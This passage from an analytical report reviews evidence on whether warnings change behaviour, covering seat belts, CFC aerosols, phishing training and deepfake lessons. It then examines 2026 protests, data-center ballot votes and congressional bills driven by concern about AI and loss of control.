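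Other campaigns of the time did little better. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, used 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews to evaluate a set of radio and television announcements, and concluded that they had little effect on seat belt use or on attitudes. A National Academies report describes a campaign that spent nearly $1 million on advertising in a fairly small area and raised belt use by four or five percentage points.

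Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein offered an explanation in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. They estimated that about one car trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury and one in 3.5 million in a death. So on almost every trip, a driver who leaves the belt off saves a little effort and comes to no harm. Drivers can't learn the true risk from this experience, because even a thousand safe trips would be compatible with a risk of disabling injury 300 times higher. But for an American who made 800 trips a year for fifty years, or 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one disabling injury would be 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000, or about one in three.

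Slovic and his colleagues then showed 79 people, mostly students, the risk of driving either for one trip or for a lifetime. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with about 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures. But the first group also read that wearing a belt was important, and the second that it wasn't necessary, so this advice may explain part of the difference. Nobody checked whether the participants wore belts later, and the researchers doubted that the effect would last as people took more trips without an accident. They thought that strictly enforced laws or automatic protection such as air bags might be the only solution.

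Seat belt laws did far more than advertising. The figures below for the American laws come from *Primary enforcement seat belt laws are effective*. A primary law lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while a secondary law lets them penalise the driver for that only after stopping them for something else.

| Measure | Change in belt use |
|---|---|
| Messages on one cable, United States | No significant difference |
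| Nearly $1 million of advertising, United States | Up 4–5 points |
| Compulsory belts, Australia, from 1970 | From just over 20% to about 75% |
| Primary laws in US states without an earlier law | Up by a median of 33 points |
| Primary laws replacing secondary ones in US states | Up by a median of 14 points |

The figures for laws come from comparing belt use before and after each law took effect, without random assignment, and the laws came with police activity and publicity. But no campaign on its own came close to raising belt use by 33 points, let alone by more than 50.

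A law also gives campaigns a more persuasive message. Snyder and Hamilton found that campaigns had a much greater impact when they announced enforcement, such as random belt checks at roadblocks. Drivers can imagine being stopped by the police more easily than they can imagine crashing. Extra policing also increases belt use, by a median of 16% in programmes in the United States and Canada, according to Public Health Law Research.

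*Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, reports that 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts. The figure was 91.9% in states with primary laws and 88.7% in states with weaker laws or none, a gap that could be due to chance. Drivers in most states in the second group can still get a ticket, so the comparison doesn't show that laws no longer matter. But most people probably now fasten their belts from habit, without thinking about crashes or fines, and taking belts for granted in this way makes them safer.

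Persuasion may still be useful, despite the results of the advertising trials. For *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022) sent automated messages for six weeks to young adults who didn't always wear a belt. At the end, 41% said they always wore one, compared with 20% of a control group. These figures rely on self-reports from the 218 participants. Unlike a television advertisement, the messages went directly to people with the bad habit. Campaigns may also have helped to get the laws passed, an effect that a trial counting belt use wouldn't measure. In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, 78% of people who saw the lifetime figures favoured compulsory protection, compared with 54% of the others.

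### Did shoppers help to save the ozone layer?

Awareness seems to have achieved much more with aerosol sprays. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled many deodorants and hair sprays, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes how an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned for an immediate ban in November 1974. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected the petition in July 1975 by three votes to two, and the United States had no ban for the next few years.

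The ban on fluorocarbon gases in aerosol products began on October 15, 1978. Aerosol emissions of these gases had already fallen 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

The 41% figure measures the fall in CFC gas, so it combines people who switched to a different product with manufacturers who changed the propellant in the same one. The household products company SC Johnson dropped CFCs worldwide in 1975, by its own account because its chief executive found the evidence convincing. Anyone who kept buying its sprays would have stopped releasing CFCs without deciding to. By 1977 manufacturers also knew that a ban was coming, because the agencies had announced their plans after the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger in September 1976.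 Shoppers' choices therefore don't account for the whole 41%, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in the United States without the warnings. Warning labels explain little of the fall, because the first ones became compulsory only after October 1977.

Still, no law required the change that happened between 1973 and 1977, and the warnings are the obvious cause. They influenced shoppers and executives at the same time, and each group had reason to watch the other. A company that expected to lose customers had a commercial motive to change its product.

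Cheap substitutes, such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, made the switch away from CFC sprays possible. When CPSC and two other agencies proposed the phaseout in 1977, they noted that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, and they expected consumers to save between $58 million and $240 million a year. The warning gave people a reason to try these products. The lower price alone probably doesn't explain the switch, because people had bought the more expensive sprays in enormous numbers before 1974.

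The warning alone would not have been enough, because about 40% of American CFC emissions came from other uses, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, for which households had no similar alternative. The agencies planned to regulate those uses later.

People acted against this shared danger even though no single can of hairspray could make any difference to the ozone layer. In Price's terms, the cost of the precaution, *c*, was negative, so it was worth taking however small the benefit. People who won't make a sacrifice for a negligible effect on a global danger may still act when no sacrifice is required.

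### Does training stop people clicking on fraudulent emails?

Phishing, in which criminals send emails that imitate a trustworthy sender, is closer to the deceptions that AI makes possible. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show advice to anyone who clicks the link.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health by sending them one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned the staff to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them, as a page to read or an interactive exercise with questions.

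Training lowered the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting a password, compared with 31% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once. A criminal may need only one click, and if a typical email fooled 10% of the workforce, training would cut clicks from about 1,980 to about 1,640.

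The average understates the training's effect on the people it reached, because only those who clicked saw it. The share who had clicked at least once rose steadily from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so on average roughly 30% had had a chance to see the advice before each new email. If the whole benefit went to them, it was about 1.7 ÷ 0.3, or nearly 6 points each. That is useful to an individual but does little to protect an organisation.

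Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had started one without finishing it. People who had finished reading a static page did no better than those who hadn't, and each additional page they completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

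Ho and colleagues suggest that interactive training may teach people something. They reason that if careful people were simply more likely to finish their training, finishing the static page should also have predicted fewer clicks. This isn't quite convincing, because the interactive exercise took more effort to finish and so may have selected more careful people. Also, only people who keep clicking can complete several static pages, which may explain why those who completed the most seemed to do so badly. The randomized comparison between the four types of training avoids these problems, and the average differences in it were small.

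Other large trials were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not protect them and could even make them more vulnerable. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and other colleagues, 2024) did find a small improvement. But Ho and colleagues point out that trained staff did no better than people who had only received an email warning them of consequences if they failed again, so the advice itself may matter less than the reminder that phishing exists.

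Older studies of phishing training often found large benefits. Many tested volunteers in laboratories, and in one study the volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. Others followed employees over time without an untrained comparison group, so clicks could have fallen just because the later emails were less tempting. One favourable study of 19,000 employees used statistical adjustment instead of random assignment. Some of the benefit in laboratories is probably real, but it depends on closer attention than people give at work. The benefit also fades. In the research Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months, and in one experiment within a month.

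Staff were better at reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that enough employees did so, quickly and for long enough, to make reporting a practical way to detect new attacks, which requires only a few people to notice each one. Ho and colleagues think employers would get more for their money from technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website, even if a tired nurse misses a misspelt web address.

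### Can people learn to spot deepfakes?

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. One group read about common errors in AI-generated images, such as extra fingers or impossible shadows. A second saw the same tips with example pictures, a third played a game of finding the errors, a fourth practised on ten images with immediate feedback, and a fifth read how AI generates images. Everyone, including a control group, then judged ten fake images and five real ones.

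The control group recognised 61% of the fakes. People who had read the tips recognised 69%, and those who had also seen examples recognised 74%. The other lessons made no significant difference. One of them, an explanation of how AI makes images, was the closest to a lesson in AI literacy. It raised the figure by only three points, which may have been chance.

Someone who calls every picture fake will catch all the fakes, so the results for real photographs matter just as much. The control group recognised 84% of these as real, and people who had seen tips with examples recognised 80%. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their test was inconclusive. The result is compatible with anything from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of nine.

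If the loss of four points is real, its importance depends on what share of the images people see are fake. With equal numbers of real and fake images, overall accuracy would rise from about 73% to 77%, so people did learn to tell them apart a little better. If a fraction *f* of images are fake, the lesson prevents 13*f* mistakes per 100 images and causes 4(1 − *f*). These are equal when *f* is about 24%, so someone who sees a smaller share of fakes would make more mistakes after the lesson. The lesson could still be worthwhile for them if believing a fake does more harm than doubting a real photograph.

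Two weeks later none of the lessons had a significant effect. People who had seen the tips still recognised about five points more fakes than the control group, but with only 764 participants left this may have been chance. The tips also go out of date, because newer image generators may draw hands correctly.

General warnings seem to do worse than specific tips. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski and colleagues warned people about deepfake videos of politicians. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, but didn't help them recognise the fake ones. Similarly, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people trusted headlines less when these were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. Labels may also fail to remove the influence of AI-written text. Geissler and colleagues cite research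 in which people found such text just as persuasive when they knew AI had written it.

With AI advice, too, it is easy to make people generally suspicious but much harder to teach them when to be suspicious. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave secondary-school students a short lesson about ChatGPT before they solved puzzles with its help. The lesson did not stop students from accepting wrong suggestions, but it led them to reject more of the correct ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a general warning also did not stop students from following a bad chatbot.

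Almost nobody has measured how people behave outside a study after such lessons. Geissler and colleagues asked participants whether they would share each image, but didn't observe what they actually shared. Three of the lessons reduced people's willingness to share images they had recognised as fake, but that effect too had gone within two weeks. Researchers could do better by following the example of the phishing trials. With people's consent, they could teach a random half of a group to check suspicious calls, wait a few months, then ring everybody with an imitation of a relative's voice and count how many hang up and ring the relative back.

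### Why did some warnings work?

Campaigners did best when they asked for a specific action that protects people whether or not they notice the danger. A seat belt works even if the driver never sees the other car. Similarly, ringing back after a suspicious call protects people even if they don't recognise a cloned voice. Training against phishing and deepfakes is harder to apply because people have to detect the deception each time, and the deceivers keep improving.

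Making a precaution easy helps, but it isn't enough. The seat belt advertisements failed even though fastening a belt takes only a couple of seconds. The aerosol case was different because the safer product was cheaper. Campaigners can sometimes lower the price themselves. The Community Guide's *New Publications Show Health Communication Works* reports that health campaigns can change behaviour when they come with free or cheaper products, such as bicycle helmets or nicotine patches.

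It is less clear that people need to see results. Feedback made students more careful with a bad chatbot, and a fine makes the cost of driving without a seat belt obvious. But people who bought pump sprays could not see the ozone layer recover. Perhaps people need to see results mainly when they have to keep doing something inconvenient.

Laws and product design produced the most dependable changes because they don't rely on everyone paying attention. In AI, for example, the automatic check on Anthropic's programming agent stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

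A shopper worried about losing control of AI has no substitute as simple as buying a pump spray instead of an aerosol can. She can choose a different chatbot, but she can't easily tell whether its maker is more careful, and her choice would hardly affect what the other companies build. A campaign about this danger would have to make people willing to accept a law. The seat belt advertisements may have had that effect, but nobody measured it.

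## Has concern about AI led to political action?

Polls suggest that tens of millions of people worry that AI could threaten human survival. Politicians are more likely to pass a law to control AI if these people press them for one, but very few have marched or petitioned about this danger. The clearest public votes against the AI industry were mainly about electricity, water and pollution.

### How many people have protested?

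On February 28, 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group whose British branch helped organise the march, called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI and counted more than 300 marchers, or about one for every 30,000 Londoners. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives about 300 at the peak, though another organiser, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day.

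Many of them had come over issues other than extinction. Transformer's reporter often heard marchers mention data centers, water use and AI companies copying artists' work. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's review of its own work, describes Pull the Plug as a group focused on the harms AI already causes. So probably far fewer than 300 people marched mainly because AI might escape human control.

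Online searches up to 2025 showed just as little interest. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The warnings of September 2026 brought in supporters. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Its first protest, in 2023, had two people. On November 21 about 1,000 marched to Downing Street to ask for an international treaty, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. That was three times the February turnout. But if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty new supporters marched, although many must live far from London.

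American protests were smaller. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports about as many outside OpenAI on October 20, as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses. At 24 people per site, the walkout would have drawn 1,200 people nationwide, but some sites may have drawn many more. In November, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic when its shares began trading and called for a ban on AI that improves itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

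| Protest in 2026 | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| London, February 28 | 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, September 17 | 24 |
| San Francisco, October 20 (one site of a national walkout) | 24 |
| Outside Anthropic, November | More than 100 |
| London, November 21 | 1,000 |
| London, December 5 | Hundreds |

The last figure comes from Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. One placard that day read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organisers had other reasons for marching. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and doesn't mention loss of control.

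More people will sign a petition than attend a protest. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and more than 100,000 people signed it. That is a lot of signatures for an issue that hardly any voters name as their top concern, but few for a petition open to the whole world.

### Did voters reject AI or data centers?

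The best evidence of political action is the vote against data centers, the warehouses full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. In spring 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the year. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states faced 41 on November 3. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. (The two lists may not have used the same definition, so the increase may not be quite eightfold.)

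Some earlier votes were just as one-sided. Residents of Monterey Park, in southern California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 for a permanent ban on data centers, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Krawczyk's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* describes a Wisconsin city that voted to create new hurdles for developers.

Opposition to data centers came from both parties. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* describes the state's August primaries, in which Democrats chose a congressional candidate who wanted a national moratorium. A Republican state representative who was a fierce critic of data centers also kept his nomination, although groups tied to an electricity company spent nearly $300,000 against him. Candidates differ on many subjects, so these results are harder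 to interpret than a direct vote on a data center.

Even the direct votes are weak evidence about whether people fear losing control of AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Someone enthusiastic about AI could still vote against a noisy data center that raises her electricity bill. A local ban also does almost nothing to reduce the danger from AI if the company can build in the next county.

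Some voters may have objected both to data centers' use of power and water and to AI itself. A survey could test this by asking each person about one of two proposed buildings, chosen at random, either an AI data center or a factory that would use the same amount of power and water. If many more people rejected the data center, the difference would measure hostility to AI. It still wouldn't show whether people hostile to AI feared extinction or unemployment.

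The towns that voted weren't typical either, since a measure often reaches the ballot because opponents have already organised. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that people are too apathetic to resist the AI industry. Voters turned out against it when the harm was local and the vote was binding.

### Did Congress respond to the public?

At the start of September 2026, Congress was paying little attention to AI. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on September 4 that the Senate was in recess and politicians were busy with other matters. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A week later, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

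By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

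These efforts are much better evidence of concern about powerful AI than the data-center votes, because local issues such as water supply don't explain a proposal to block a dangerous model. But they show concern among politicians rather than the public. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the Sanders and Casar bill, which came first. Members who called for action within days of the warnings were probably reacting to the news themselves, since there had been little time for pressure from voters to build.

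Members of Congress also risk little by proposing a bill. They introduce more than 10,000 in a typical two-year term, and only a few in every hundred become law. None of the three AI proposals had passed by early December, and the SAFE AI Act had a single Republican backer. A vote that lost a member money or party support would show more commitment.

Congressional offices record the calls and letters they receive, and these records would help separate public pressure from politicians' own alarm. If calls about AI rose in September and members who received more of them were more likely to back a bill, the public probably had some influence. Researchers would have to account for worried voters' tendency to elect worried politicians.

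### Did a frightening film create the nuclear freeze movement?

People who hope a vivid warning will mobilise the public often mention *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on November 20, 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that drew attention to an issue and mobilised people, citing a 1989 study by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak.

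*Fallout from The Day After* examined attitudes related to nuclear war. Warnings tend to change attitudes and intentions more than behaviour, so the study can't show that the film *The Day After* led anyone to protest.

The evidence that the film changed opinions is mixed. National polls from just before and just after the broadcast found little change in views on defence policy. A 1986 reassessment of the film's effects was titled *Half a Nation Saw Nuclear War and Nobody Blinked?* Views may have changed little partly because most people already knew a nuclear war would be terrible, and polls had shown large majorities in favour of halting the arms race well before the film.

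The mass movement against nuclear weapons also began before the film. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners took this "freeze" to churches and town meetings. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters backed the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, six months before the film aired on television.

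*The Day After* therefore can't have created the movement, though it gave campaigners something to organise around. In Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the story takes place, residents held a candlelight vigil. The film may have mattered more for its effect on President Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty removing a whole class of missiles, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted agreements, so it's unclear how much the film contributed.

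Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the film worked because people in 1983 could still remember Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. These memories are a good explanation for why nuclear war seemed real to them in a way that losing control of AI doesn't. But people had the same memories throughout the 1970s, when protest against nuclear weapons was much weaker. The movement grew when the arms race got worse and campaigners had a demand short enough to print on a ballot paper.

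In London alone, AI campaigners have asked for a pause, a treaty and citizens' assemblies, which would let ordinary people decide how companies may develop AI. The American group Irreplaceable has chosen "Freeze AI Now" as its demand. KQED reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions founded the group, and that it started only in August 2026. Forsberg's nuclear freeze campaign took about two years to get from its first appeal to the New York demonstration, so it's too early to conclude that the American AI campaign has failed.

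Even a successful movement can lose an election. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the nuclear freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it. Voters could favour a freeze and still care more about the economy, which also mattered more to them than AI in 2026.

### Why do so few worried people act?

In 1983 the Dutch sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed people in a community near Amsterdam before and after a huge demonstration in The Hague against nuclear missiles. About 74% sympathised with the protest, and campaigners had reached 59% with some kind of appeal to take part, but only 10% intended to go and 4% went. So even a very successful protest can fail to draw most of its sympathisers, many of whom never planned to attend.

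YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, but only 1,000 people marched in November 2026. That is far fewer than 4% of British adults, which would be about two million people. Complacency is one possible reason for the low turnout. But people can be concerned about AI without wanting a pause, and those who do want one may have other reasons for not marching.

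One is that a single person's act almost never decides the outcome. Suppose a strict AI law would cut everyone's chance of an early death by one percentage point, and a Londoner values that reduction in her own risk at £20,000. If one extra marcher has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the law passed, marching is worth 2p to her, but the fare and the lost afternoon cost her £40. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described how people can all want something and still each have good reason to leave the work to others.

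The sum changes if she cares about other people. Seventy million others in Britain would each gain 2p too, or £1.4 million altogether. Marching would then be worth its cost if she gave a stranger's safety one 35,000th of the weight she gave her own. So odds of one in a million don't give a worried and slightly generous person a reason to stay at home. To stay at home, she would have to think the odds were far worse, doubt that the law would work, or, as is surely common, not do sums like this at all.

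Olson's argument also applies to every other large cause. One marcher in New York in 1982 made no more difference than one AI protester does now, and Monterey Park's ban would have passed by nearly 9,000 votes whatever any one resident did. The argument helps explain why most people never protest about anything, but it can't by itself explain why AI draws smaller crowds than other subjects. The difference in effort may explain part of the contrast with the data-center votes, because someone already at a polling station can answer one more question in a few seconds.

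People may also stay away from protests because they don't know how many others agree with them. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI may expect few others to join a protest.

But correcting the mistake might not help. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to attend. Those who learned that more were going than they had expected became less likely to go, apparently because they felt they weren't needed. News outlets also publicised the finding that most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the American protests that followed were small, though this is weak evidence because many people never see such polls.

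Disagreement among leaders may also keep people at home. People who can't judge a technical danger often follow politicians they trust. Democrats in Congress called for action after the September warnings, while Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republicans dismissed them as an attempt to make money. President Trump also rejected the warnings. If this explanation is right, the effect should be much stronger among Republicans than Democrats. The growing gap in fear between liberals and conservatives fits that, but the small turnout in San Francisco doesn't fit it well, because the city is overwhelmingly Democratic. Reagan's opposition also didn't stop the nuclear freeze movement. Divided leadership can even help a movement by giving it allies in one party and an opponent in the other.

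The last suggestion is that no organisation offers worried people an easy next step. This was more plausible in 2023, when only two people took part in PauseAI UK's protest, than after September 2026. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* asks Americans to call Congress. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited them to sign a petition or find the nearest walkout, and listed 18 partner organisations, including a nurses' union and the Women's March.

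People don't always take political action, even when it is easy. *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, an open letter on Resistbot that people could sign by text message, got 135 signatures in its first few days. It was one of many letters by strangers on the site, so most people worried about AI had probably never heard of it. They may need someone to ask them to act. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a visit from a canvasser raised voter turnout by about nine percentage points among the people it reached, while telephone calls made little difference.

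### How could researchers tell these explanations apart?

The simplest way to find out what stops concerned people from acting would be an experiment with several thousand people who are very concerned about losing control of AI and want a law to prevent it. Researchers could divide them at random into groups and remove a different obstacle for each. One group would learn how many people in their own town agreed with them. Another would get a message from a politician in their own party who supported the bill. A third would get a visit from a neighbour with a phone number and a short script for calling their representative. A fourth would see good evidence that earlier campaigns had changed laws. A control group would learn only that the bill existed.

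With people's consent, the researchers would then count their calls to Congress instead of asking whether they intended to call. If the neighbour's visit worked and the other messages didn't, people had mainly lacked an easy step or an invitation. If the politician's message worked, and worked best on Republicans, disagreement among leaders had kept people from acting. Evidence about earlier campaigns should help most if people had thought that acting was futile.

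An experiment testing whether a message leads people to act would have to be large because so few people do. If 1% of the control group called and the message doubled that to 2%, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An experiment measuring attendance at a march would need far more, since fewer people march than call.

Another group could get all four kinds of help. If its members still rated the danger as serious and agreed that a call was worth five minutes, but hardly any of them called, complacency would be a much better explanation than it is now. Researchers should also ask what else these people did that month, because someone who spent every evening campaigning about hospitals may have been busy rather than complacent.
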